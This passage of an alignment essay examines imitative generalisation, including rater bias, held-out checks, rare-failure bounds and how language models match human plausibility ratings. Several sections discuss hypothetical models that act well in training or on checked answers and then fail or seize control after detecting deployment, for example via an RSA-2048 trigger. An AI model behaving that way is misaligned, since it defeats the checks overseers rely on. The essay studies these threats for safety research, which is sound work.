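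A model can be far below this ceiling and still predict the average rating better than another person would. One rater's expected correlation with the average of five others is √(0.5 × 0.83), or 0.65, so a model that reaches 0.8 does better. Dividing 0.8 by the ceiling gives the model's estimated correlation with the average of an unlimited number of raters, which is 0.88.

Reliability also depends on how much the hypotheses vary. If V and W are both 4, single-rater reliability is 0.5. Late in a search, all the remaining candidates may look good, and V might fall to 0.25. Single-rater reliability is then 0.06, and the ceiling with five raters is only 0.49. Checking an imitator on those candidates takes far more ratings than on a mixed pool.

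The ceiling counts shared bias as part of what the model should learn. Suppose the bias accounts for a quarter of V and is unrelated to the true value. A model that output the true values would correlate with the average of five raters at √0.75 × 0.91, or 0.79, while a model that also copied the bias could reach 0.91. Developers therefore can't identify the errors raters share by measuring how well a model agrees with them.

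### Disagreement over what follows from a sentence

The most thorough evidence on disagreement comes from natural language inference, in which people read one sentence and judge whether a second is true. The task resembles the likelihood question because raters in both must take something as given. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) reports that disagreements persist as researchers collect more ratings or give raters more context.

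They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 workers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". The ratings of any two workers had an average correlation of 0.48, so the 0.5 in the example above is realistic. They then dropped a few sentence pairs and 51 of the 509 workers, whose ratings were outliers or too few, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

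Pavlick and Kwiatkowski corrected for differences in how workers used the scale by rescaling each worker's ratings within each batch of 20 to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes the effect of a worker rating generously or using only the middle of the slider. It also removes real differences between batches, because a batch of mostly true sentences gets the same mean as a batch of mostly false ones. They accept this because they only compare ratings of the same pair. A prior model has to compare hypotheses across batches, so it would need a different correction.

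If disagreement were only noise, the ratings of a pair should form one bell curve around a single answer. One study tested this by fitting a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of each pair's ratings, then checking how well each predicted ten held-back ratings. The mixture generally predicted them better, and for 20% of pairs it had a second group with a weight above 0.2. In one case, raters split over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. When raters split like this, the average can fall between the two groups, at a value few people would give.

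The ratings for most pairs formed a single group, but the raters may still have held different beliefs, because beliefs that vary smoothly from person to person would also produce one bell curve. No one rated the same pair twice, so the study also couldn't separate differences between people from one person's changes of mind.

In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for two words, 0.41 for two sentences, and 0.56 for a paragraph followed by a sentence. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain the higher variance. But tiredness shouldn't sort people into distinct groups, and the mixture's advantage over the single bell curve, which is a sign of such groups, also doubled between words and sentences, then stayed level for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people use the same default reading when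 they have little context, and that more text gives them more room to reason differently. If that is right, raters will disagree more about a hypothesis several pages long than about a sentence.

A small group of raters can appear split, or appear to agree, by chance. If 60% of people favour one of two answers, a sample of five will produce a majority for the other answer about a third of the time. The standard error of the measured share is 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 with 100. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 ratings per item, for this reason. Two of its three parts contain only items on which just three of the five original raters agreed, so they should show more disagreement than a random sample. The third part covers the whole development set of a task in which people choose the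 more plausible of two explanations, much like a comparison of two hypotheses. Few datasets have that many raters, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on training language models with ambiguous labels, still uses ChaosNLI.

Newer collections tend to have more items and fewer raters per item. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people rated each of about 30,700 dialogue continuations. In pilot studies, people could say whether a reply was reasonable, but they struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. Subasic and colleagues concluded that forced comparisons add noise and lower agreement, and switched to a yes-or-no question.

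Low agreement isn't always a fault, so this doesn't necessarily count against Barnes's preference for comparisons. If two hypotheses are equally plausible, raters should split evenly, and the Bradley–Terry fit then correctly estimates a gap of zero. But raters who see no difference in plausibility may choose on some other basis, such as which option is better written. If most of them prefer the same option for its writing, the fit will estimate a gap that has nothing to do with plausibility.

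### The conjunction fallacy

Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, because probabilities must obey certain rules. For example, two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Tversky and Kahneman tested this rule with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

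The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read it that way. The bank teller averaged 3.5 and the feminist bank teller 5.6, and 82% of people rated the second higher. Random error can hardly explain a two-point gap with 119 raters. Most people seemed to judge how well Linda fitted each description, since the average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at 0.98.

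Expertise in the subject didn't help. Physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. They tended to rank partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, below the combination of partial paralysis and shortness of breath, even though the combination can't be more likely than partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of their answers made this mistake. Nearly all the physicians confirmed they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms besides each one listed.

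Betting and statistical training made people less likely to rate "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", but many still made this error. When people chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated her as more probable. But training helped only when the two statements were shown side by side. When they were part of a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, about the same share as beginners.

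Some psychologists attribute the mistake to the word "probability", which has several everyday meanings. People make the mistake much less often when asked about frequencies. This explanation makes the raters seem more reasonable, but their ratings are still a problem because the search needs probabilities. Barnes's raters answer the question "how plausible is z?", which invites people to judge how coherent a story is.

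One participant admitted that the rule was valid, then told the researchers, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A prior model learns from such opinions. In a valid prior, adding a claim that has an even chance of being true, given the rest of the page, lowers the page's log probability by 0.7 nats. If the claim makes the page more convincing and raters raise their rating by 0.3 nats instead, the error is 1 nat. Ten such claims produce an error of 10 nats, which is more than the 9.2-nat lead that the wolf-like description had over the white-pixel rule.

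Raters can judge a more detailed hypothesis more probable than a simpler one even when they rate each separately. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which each group saw only one of two predictions, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to exclude the extra event in the longer one. The group that saw the longer prediction still rated it more probable than the other group rated the shorter one.

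### Judging from a few imagined cases

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes a process that would explain both the random error and some of the shared bias. To judge how likely something is, a person recalls or imagines a few cases and counts how often it happens. Each judgement draws on a new set of cases, so the answer changes from one occasion to the next.

The raw count would give extreme answers. Someone who remembers throwing one ball at a coconut, and hitting it, would conclude that they always hit. The model therefore assumes that people temper the count, as if they had also seen b successes and b failures. With N imagined cases, the average estimate of an event with probability p is

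(Np + b) / (N + 2b)

When b is 1, the coconut thrower estimates two thirds. This correction makes estimates from small samples more accurate overall, but it pulls everyone's estimates towards one half, so researchers can't remove this bias by averaging over people.

The effect is severe for very improbable hypotheses. Suppose people imagine ten cases and b is 1. The wolf-like description, with a probability of 1 in 100, gets an average estimate of 0.092, and the white-pixel rule, at 1 in a million, gets 0.083. The gap between their log probabilities shrinks from 9.2 nats to 0.1. Even with 100 imagined cases and b at 0.27, a value that Zhu and colleagues derive from how often English texts use phrases such as "fair chance", the gap is only 1.5 nats. These calculations apply the model well beyond its evidence, which concerns everyday weather, and people may reject a silly rule by reasoning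 about it without imagining any cases. Still, the calculations give a reason to doubt stated probabilities near zero.

The conjunction fallacy follows if people imagine fewer cases when they have two things to check. Suppose one event has a probability of 0.05, and that event together with a second has a probability of 0.04. With b at 1, the average estimate is 0.125 for the first event if people imagine ten cases, and 0.19 for the pair if they imagine four. A page of background assumptions contains many more things to check. If people imagine fewer cases as the page grows, their estimates for long hypotheses will drift towards one half when they should fall towards zero.

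A rival account by Costello and Watts assumes that people count correctly but misremember some cases, with probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d. For single events the two accounts predict identical averages whenever d equals b/(N + 2b). They differ on conditional probabilities, which are what the likelihood question asks for. In the sampling account, a person who assumes z simply imagines cases in which z is true. In the misremembering account, the person searches memory for cases of z and counts those in which y also holds, misreading both. The average estimate of y given z is

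[(1 − 2d)²P(y and z) + d(1 − 2d)(P(y) + P(z)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d)P(z) + d]

As P(z) approaches zero, this reduces to (1 − 2d)P(y) + d, which is the estimate people would give for y without any hypothesis. This happens because nearly all the cases they take for z are then misread. If people judged this way, they could not rate answers under the white-pixel rule, and their ratings would only reflect how plausible each answer seemed to begin with.

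To compare the accounts, Zhu and colleagues had 59 students estimate the chances of weather events in England three times each, including closely related pairs such as "icy" and "frosty". They combined the answers into eight quantities that should average zero if the misremembering account is right. Seven of the eight differed from zero, all in the direction the sampling account predicts. The sampling account also gave the best fit to the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, and of 52 of 84 in a second experiment. But when Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers rather than averages and allowed large numbers of imagined cases, the misremembering account did as well in the first experiment and better in the second.

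That leaves the mechanism unsettled. The result on conditional questions mildly supports the likelihood model, but neither experiment asked people to assume something they found absurd. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) has since extended the sampling account to choices and confidence judgements, so it may apply to comparisons as well as to stated probabilities.

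### When the text argues for itself

The text of a hypothesis in a search can include reasons to believe it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such reasons change plausibility ratings. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. Each question was paired with its correct answer and with one wrong answer, making 200 question-and-answer pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one argument for the answer and one against it, each at most two sentences long.

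Raters saw an answer with no argument, with the argument for it, with the argument against it, or with both. They rated its plausibility from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). Each pair received five ratings in each condition, for a total of 3,000 new ratings and 1,000 from an earlier study that had used no arguments. The average ratings were:

| Argument shown | Social, correct | Social, wrong | General, correct | General, wrong |
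|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating, by more than a full point if the answer was correct. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, readers start to wonder whether it is only plausible. Because the rise for wrong answers and the fall for correct ones nearly cancelled, arguments in favour changed the overall average by only 0.1 points on the social questions and not at all on the others. The shift in the distribution of ratings was statistically significant in every comparison except the one for arguments in favour on the social questions (p = 0.069).

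Since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, some of the change could reflect a different group of raters. The ratings with arguments for and against were all new, so comparing them avoids this problem. The same answer scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher when raters read the case for it than when they read the case against it.

Showing raters arguments narrowed the gap between their ratings of correct and wrong answers. On the social questions, the gap fell from 1.8 points to about 1 with a supporting argument and to 0.9 with an opposing one. Showing both arguments kept the ratings of wrong answers from rising much, but the gap was still only 1.0. On the general questions, it fell from 1.9 points to between 1.1 and 1.5. An argument can legitimately change a rating by reminding people of something they had overlooked, such as that a dropped glass might bounce if it landed on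 a trampoline. But if that were the only effect, the gap should have widened.

The effect on weak answers is the most worrying for a search. Two pages can make the same claims, one plainly and the other with two sentences of support for each claim. If raters treat the claims as they treated the wrong answers, the second page will get the higher prior. GPT-4o wrote its arguments without feedback on whether they worked. In a search, the ratings provide that feedback, and better-argued versions of a weak hypothesis will score higher.

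Supporting arguments also sway language models used as raters. Palta and colleagues gave the same material to 17 models, the newest from early 2025, and supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as for people. Supporting arguments also raised the models' ratings of correct answers, but lowered people's. An imitator of human raters built on such a model would have to learn from human ratings of texts that include arguments, because ratings of statements alone don't reflect this difference.

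### Whether a better prior is available

A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily good at it, but argued that we can't get better priors than the best prior of an "amplified" human, meaning a person with AI systems to help them think. If that person decides a neural network's prior is better than their own, they can use it. She also replied that science collects more data, which improves the likelihood, but scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data.

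She is right that the human prior only has to be better than the preferences built into a neural network, and people who get the Linda problem wrong can still see that a breed name doesn't refer to the snow. But her reply concerns the best prior a person could give with assistance, while M_prior learns from the ratings people actually give. With squared error on log ratings, it learns their average, which is the true value plus the shared bias. A larger model or a million more ratings will only bring it closer to that average, including the bias.

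People's ratings can also differ from what they would say on reflection. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 physicians the mistakes in their own rankings, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. A model trained on those rankings would have learned the mistakes.

The assistance therefore has to reach raters while they are rating. One simple form is software that flags every case in which a rater scores a hypothesis above a shorter version of it, and prompts the rater to look again. Such checks are more important if raters follow Barnes's suggestion for hypotheses that combine many claims, which is that people needn't calculate the prior and could just judge whether a change makes it better or worse. Adding "and is active in the feminist movement" is such a change, and 85% of the students thought it made the statement more probable.

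Letting people adopt a neural network's prior doesn't solve the problem either, because the same biases can affect their judgement of which prior is better. Giving them arguments adds another risk, given how far two sentences from GPT-4o moved people's ratings. If every rater consults the same assistant, its mistakes become part of the shared bias. The raters would then agree with each other more, which would raise the measured reliability and the noise ceiling even as the average rating moved further from the true value.

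## What held-out human ratings can and cannot guarantee

Even if the raters share biases, developers need to know how well a model copies their ratings. They usually test this by keeping some rated cases out of training and comparing the model's ratings of those cases with the raters' own. The main safety claim for imitative generalisation, which concerns the final predictor M_test, relies on these held-out ratings.

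### People make the step to the new questions

A network trained only on D would have to generalise from huskies on snow to huskies on grass. In imitative generalisation, people take that step when they use the winning hypothesis to label a random sample of D′. If a tenth of the huskies in D′ are on grass, then about a tenth of those in the sample will be too. M_test therefore learns from people's labels for huskies on grass, which would mislead the other network, and only has to generalise from the sample to the rest of D′. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls this kind of generalisation "purely imitative".

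Developers can't reduce labelling by reusing the likelihood model M_L on D′. M_L learned from questions in D, so it would still have to generalize from D to D′. Christiano told a commenter that developers should use separate models or train one model on both D and D′.

One objection is that this only moves the network's bias back a step. A commenter on Christiano's post illustrated it with two networks of different designs that learn from the same human labels. The networks will almost certainly disagree on some inputs, and the labels can't be the reason. Christiano didn't deny this. When he wrote that the generalisation comes entirely from human beliefs, he meant generalisation from one kind of data to another. He expected the remaining bias to matter little with plentiful i.i.d. labels.

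This is acceptable for two reasons. First, both networks have to fit people's labels across the whole range of D′, so the more labels there are, the less the networks can differ. Second, held-out ratings measure whatever bias remains. If M_test mislabels 5% of D′, a random sample of 1,000 held-out cases from D′ will contain about 50 of its mistakes, give or take 7, whatever the network's design. Held-out cases from D would not reveal these mistakes, because a network that detects white pixels could label them all correctly.

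Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who responded to Christiano's post, argued that performance depends on the network's bias even when the cases are i.i.d. Countless rules fit any finite set of labels but disagree about the next case, so a network that gets the next case right must already have been biased towards a suitable rule. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, recognised this as the no-free-lunch theorem and doubted that it mattered for safety. He replied that a network with an unsuitable bias would do badly on held-out cases, so nobody would deploy it. Hubinger had in mind a worse kind of bias, towards networks that pursue aims of their own and might do well on the held-out cases but misbehave later.

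Shah's reply is convincing for errors common enough to appear in a check, and we can calculate how common they have to be.

### What a clean check shows

Suppose developers check n random answers from M_test and find no bad ones, where a bad answer is one that people who assume the chosen hypothesis would clearly reject. If a share π of all its answers are bad, the probability of a clean check is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, solve the same problem for small drug trials in which no patient comes to harm. They set this probability equal to α, the risk of error one is willing to accept, and solve for the highest rate that is still plausible:

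π = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the formula gives a bound of roughly 3/n for any large n. With 1,000 checks that find no bad answers, the bound is 0.3%, so a million answers could still contain about 3,000 bad ones.

| Checked answers, none bad | 95% upper bound on the rate | Bad answers this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 |
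| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

As the last row shows, people would have to check 3 million answers to be confident that a model gives at most one bad answer in a million, which would take about 12 working years.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives the 3/n rule and warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove there is none. It also raises the question of how thoroughly investigators looked for harm. This is a difficulty with human ratings because raters make mistakes. Suppose 5% of held-out labels are mistakes. A perfect model would disagree with about 50 of 1,000 labels, and a model that is wrong 1% of the time would disagree with about 60. A difference of 10 could easily be chance. Developers can avoid this problem by having five more people label each disputed case, which takes only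 about 300 extra ratings.

The bound also assumes that developers test only one model. Suppose they train 100 versions, each with a true rate of 0.3%, and keep one that passes. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean check, so if the versions fail on different cases, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes. To get a bound that holds for all 100 versions at once, developers must divide α by 100, which raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.76%. The same problem arises when a developer keeps adjusting one model until it passes on the same held-out cases.

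Even a valid bound limits only the average error rate over D′. If 1 in 1,000 of the photographs shows a husky on grass, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and M_test could mislabel every such photograph without the check revealing it. Developers who know that a group matters can check it separately, but bounding its error rate at 1% takes 300 checks within the group with no errors found.

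The bound also doesn't hold when someone picks the inputs. In reply to a commenter, Christiano said that an image classifier built by his method would still be open to adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier), even if D and D′ were random halves of the same dataset. Searching for the highest-rated hypothesis is also a way of picking inputs, so the i.i.d. argument applies much better to M_test than to M_prior.

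### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that meets the i.i.d. condition perfectly and is still dangerous. Developers train it on N human answers, then use it on 10N more questions from the same pool. The model cannot distinguish training from use, but it gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N).

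The chance that this shows up at least once in the N training cases is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

The chance that it happens at least once in the 10N uses is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

So the most likely outcome, at about 57%, is that the model shows no sign of trouble in training and then fails in use. More labels don't help if use grows in proportion, because N cancels out of both results.

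Christiano conceded that the scheme still only bounds average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training must be dealt with some other way. He said his remark that neural networks are fine had been "sweeping these issues under the rug". But he thought the scheme still achieved something important, because without it people lack the knowledge to tell good answers from bad ones on D′, so the model may not even be right on average, and no amount of testing would reveal it. The scheme leaves an ordinary robustness problem, which he hoped to solve with some extension of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on those.

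Rare failures of this kind occur in language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five small open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Small samples could also rank models wrongly. For example, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of answers per request reached about 1,000.

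Some of this rise may be false alarms, because a trained classifier labeled the answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The study still shows that a single answer per request reveals little.

Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling to measure rare failures with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, this gives the right rate for the original model. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, developers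 have to know what kind of failure to look for, and if the altered model almost never produces it, the estimate will usually be far too low.

That method deals with unlucky draws on a given question, but M_test usually gives a fixed number for each question, so its rare failures will mostly be on rare questions. To study that case, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took a small test set and measured, for each query, the probability p that the model would produce a certain dangerous output, even if it had never done so. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line estimates the highest probability in a much larger set.

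Of the forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries made from only 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but noting only that nothing went wrong in 900 queries would have given no forecast.

Developers could try something similar with M_test, using its largest errors on held-out ratings to predict its largest errors in a million answers. Noise in the ratings would make this harder, because many of the largest gaps between model and rater would be the rater's mistakes. The method also works only if severe failures are extreme cases of milder ones. If Kokotajlo's model gave its catastrophic answer at random, anyone who knew which answer to look for could read that answer's small probability from the model's outputs on any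 question. If it gave that answer only to questions with some rare feature, and was accurate on all the others, there would be no trend in its errors to extrapolate.

### Checking answers during use

Hubinger also objected that training cases and later cases can't really be draws from one pool, because developers train the model on the first and use it on the second, at a later time. If a model can detect the difference, it can behave well in training and badly afterwards.

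He therefore credited Christiano's scheme with a different virtue, which he called verifiability. At any time, people can use the chosen hypothesis to answer one of the questions themselves and compare their answer with the model's. If they choose the questions at random, they get a representative sample of how the model behaves in use. A network trained only on D cannot be checked this way, because nobody knows the right answers on D′.

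Shah doubted that verifiability added anything, and asked how it would help in an example. Suppose D records new COVID cases per day for the last 14 days, D′ covers the next 14, and the hypothesis is a formula for exponential growth. People apply the formula to a random sample of days in D′, and a model learns to copy their answers. The model might have learned to give the formula's answer until someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor at the time. After that, it predicts a billion cases so that everyone hides indoors and it can take over. Developers can't fake the factors in training, so the factors would show that an input came from a later date.

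Hubinger answered that the checks continue while people use the model, so its answers can be checked after the change just as they could before it. Shah asked how this differed from the standard practice of testing on held-out cases. He argued that the developer is randomly splitting the cases that arise in use into checked and unchecked parts and then applying the usual i.i.d. reasoning, so no new term is needed.

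By the end, Shah and Hubinger agreed on nearly everything of substance. The checked cases have to come from the same distribution as the cases in use, because otherwise the checks don't bound the error in use. The training cases can come from a different distribution, but then the model will probably do badly on the checks. Hubinger accepted Shah's summary that using the same distribution matters for capability in training and for safety in checking.

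Suppose people check a random 1% of answers during use. On average, 99 bad answers will go out before one is checked, however common bad answers are. If every answer turns bad on a certain date, the checks reveal it within about 100 answers. If 1 in 1,000 turns bad, it takes about 100,000 answers, or ten days for a system that gives 10,000 a day. If the checkers need a week to reply, another week's bad answers go out. And if the model can predict which answers people will check, it can behave well on only those, as both Hubinger and Shah noted, though Hubinger didn't expect real randomness to be hard to get.

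They still disagreed about a kind of check that would take people less work. Hubinger suggested that instead of working out each answer themselves, people could read a justification from the model, and it would be enough if this convinced them that they would have reached the same answer. Shah objected that a person can be convinced of something false. Hubinger shared the concern but pointed out that debate already relies on a similar assumption. Shah's caution seems right for plausibility ratings, given how much short arguments changed raters' judgments in the study by Palta and colleagues. A checker who sees the model's reasons first is no longer giving the rating that the model was supposed to imitate, so checkers should give their own ratings before they see the model's rating or reasons.

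### When an average is good enough

If 99 bad answers go out before anyone notices, the damage depends on what people do with them. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Labelling dog photographs fits this definition, but a forecast that a country uses to decide whether to prepare for an epidemic may not.

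He also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that a single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from any one of them. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision is then at most about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the number of decisions T grows. With a constant of 1 and k = 100, the bound after 10,000 decisions is ρ per decision, which is no assurance because the loss on any decision is at most ρ anyway. The bound falls to a tenth of ρ after a million decisions and a hundredth after 100 million. Faster retraining lowers k, so the bound becomes useful sooner.

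Christiano argued that under these conditions, developers don't have to worry about changes in the inputs. The model may do badly at first, but retraining on the new cases will restore its performance, and the losses in the meantime are small by assumption. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simpler learning problems, in which the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters. For neural networks he had only a heuristic argument, although he knew of no experiments that contradicted it. He also warned that a system can be unsafe even if each decision has low stakes, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

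The formula is a fair measure of the value of held-out ratings for M_test. A bound on average error is mostly enough when each answer matters little and people keep checking and retraining. But if a single answer could be disastrous, 1,000 checks that find no errors are weak evidence, and it would be more sensible to have people review every answer before anyone acts on it. In both cases, the checks only compare M_test with people who assume the chosen hypothesis, so M_test can pass every check even if that hypothesis is wrong.

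### Changing questions and changing raters

The i.i.d. argument treats D′ as a fixed pool that developers can sample today. This holds for a folder of photographs but not for Christiano's own example, questions about the coming years, because people haven't yet thought of many of the questions they will ask in three years. Jones and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their forecasts, which assume that test queries and later queries come from one distribution. They note that data from a trial release would narrow the difference between the two but wouldn't account for changes over time.

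Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Their models generated text, and a model that outputs ratings may be less sensitive to wording. Still, an error rate measured for M_test on questions in one style may not hold when users phrase them differently.

The raters also change as some leave, others join, and those who stay learn things or tire of the task. A model trained on spring ratings can pass every check against spring's raters and still disagree with autumn's. Developers can't tell from the model's errors alone whether the questions or the raters have changed.

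They can find out by having the autumn raters rate some of the spring's cases again. Suppose each rating comes from a different person, and single ratings of a case vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 nats, as in the earlier example of averaging. The difference between a spring rating and an autumn rating of the same case then has a standard deviation of about 2.5 nats. Its average over 200 cases has a standard error of 0.18, so a shift of half a nat in the raters' judgments would show clearly. If the old cases get the same ratings but M_test does worse on new ones, the questions have probably changed.

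Developers then have to decide whether to retrain M_test to match the new raters. Retraining will improve the model if the raters have learned something true about the subject, but may make it worse if the developer has merely switched to a cheaper labelling firm. Either way, the old checks apply only to the old model, so a team that retrains every month needs 1,000 new clean checks each month to keep its bound of 0.3%.

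### Models that cannot learn the judgement

A model may also be too weak to learn the judgement, as Barnes concedes. This is the easiest failure to detect, because the model will do badly on held-out ratings. Developers can also tell whether more labels would help. Suppose M_test's average error on held-out cases is 1.00 nats with 10,000 labels, 0.97 with 20,000 and 0.96 with 40,000, while a second group of raters predicts the same ratings to within 0.5 nats. More labels will hardly narrow that gap, so the problem is probably the model or its training.

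A tolerable average error isn't enough to justify using a weak model, because its errors aren't random. Where the model can't reproduce people's reasoning, it relies on whatever pattern is easiest to learn, so the network's own bias determines which cases it gets wrong. A model that can't learn to recognise a wolf-like face may rely on the snow instead, even though people labelled plenty of huskies on grass. Its average error will look small if such huskies are rare. Developers can check for this by sorting the held-out errors by breed and background, and can have people rate the groups where the model does badly until a better model is available.

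## How closely current models match human plausibility ratings

Studies in which language models and people rate the same short texts give the most direct evidence on how well M_prior and M_L might work. The best models now predict the average human rating better than one more person would. They do worst on texts that people find borderline. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that people would agree too.

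Older work includes Vera, a 2023 model that estimates the plausibility of commonsense statements, and a 2022 SemEval task on phrases that clarify how-to guides.

### Word meanings in short stories

Several teams used the 2026 SemEval task on ambiguous words to compare training losses, and their results also show how closely different kinds of model match human ratings. According to the SemEval task description, each story has three sentences that set the scene and a fourth containing a word with two possible meanings. Each story comes in three versions, one with no ending and two with different endings, which usually favour one of the meanings. People rate both meanings in each version, so every story yields six items. *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Islam and Erana, 2026) reports 633 stories and 3,798 items, 930 of them in the test set, while *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka,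 Micallef and colleagues, 2026) reports 942 test items. No ambiguous word appears in both the training and test sets, so a trained model is tested on words for which it has seen no ratings.

The rating scale is comparative. A 1 means the meaning is impossible, a 3 means it is one of several equally plausible meanings, and a 5 means it is the only plausible one. A rating resembles a likelihood in that one answer can become more probable only if the others become less so.

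Gehring (2026), in *Evaluation Phase Starting Now*, told participants that the ranking would use the mean of the Spearman correlation and the share of predictions within one standard deviation of the human average, which the task calls accuracy. These are some of the test results:

| System | Rank correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SRCB, the winning team | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| COGNAC, the average of six models with three prompts each | 0.83 | 0.88 |
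| GPT-4o, shown similar stories with human ratings | 0.755 | 0.798 |
| GPT-4o, given decision rules | 0.731 | 0.794 |
| GPT-5.2, given the same decision rules | 0.717 | 0.760 |
| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned on human ratings | 0.527 | 0.639 |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned on human ratings | 0.491 | 0.631 |
| Regression on sentence embeddings | 0.109 | 0.513 |

Islam and Erana report the first two results. Sumanathilaka and colleagues report the results for GPT-4o with similar stories and for Qwen. The others come from Wu and colleagues, whose decision rules require the model to judge the opening, the ambiguous sentence and the ending separately. For example, if the ending clearly contradicts a meaning, the model must rate that meaning 1 or 2.

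Wu and colleagues concluded that prompting a large model works much better than fine-tuning a small one. Their own results support this, but their fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, reached a correlation of only 0.49, while other teams reached 0.70 to 0.72 with the same model. Part of the gap they found between prompting and fine-tuning therefore comes from how they trained DeBERTa. Their ELECTRA model also fell from 0.644 on the development set to 0.527 on the test set, which has different ambiguous words, and they attribute the drop to overfitting. A prior model would face a similar change in inputs whenever a search reached a new kind of hypothesis.

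The prompted models barely needed human ratings. GPT-4o reached 0.741 with no examples, and Sumanathilaka and colleagues raised this only to 0.755 by adding the most similar training stories and their ratings to the prompt. Nearly all its skill must therefore come from its original training on text. This is convenient, but GPT-4o isn't imitating any particular group of raters, and the search formula assumes the prior of a specific group.

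Newer models weren't reliably closer to human ratings. The difference in correlation between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 wasn't statistically significant, though GPT-4o's small lead in accuracy was. The prompt mattered more, since GPT-5.2 scored only 0.635 with five rated examples instead of the decision rules. On the development set, Islam and Erana got a better combined score from GPT-5 mini than from GPT-5.1 with every prompt except the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model that is better at finding the correct reading of a story isn't necessarily better at predicting how five members of the public will rate it.

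### Why the accuracy score is easier where people disagree

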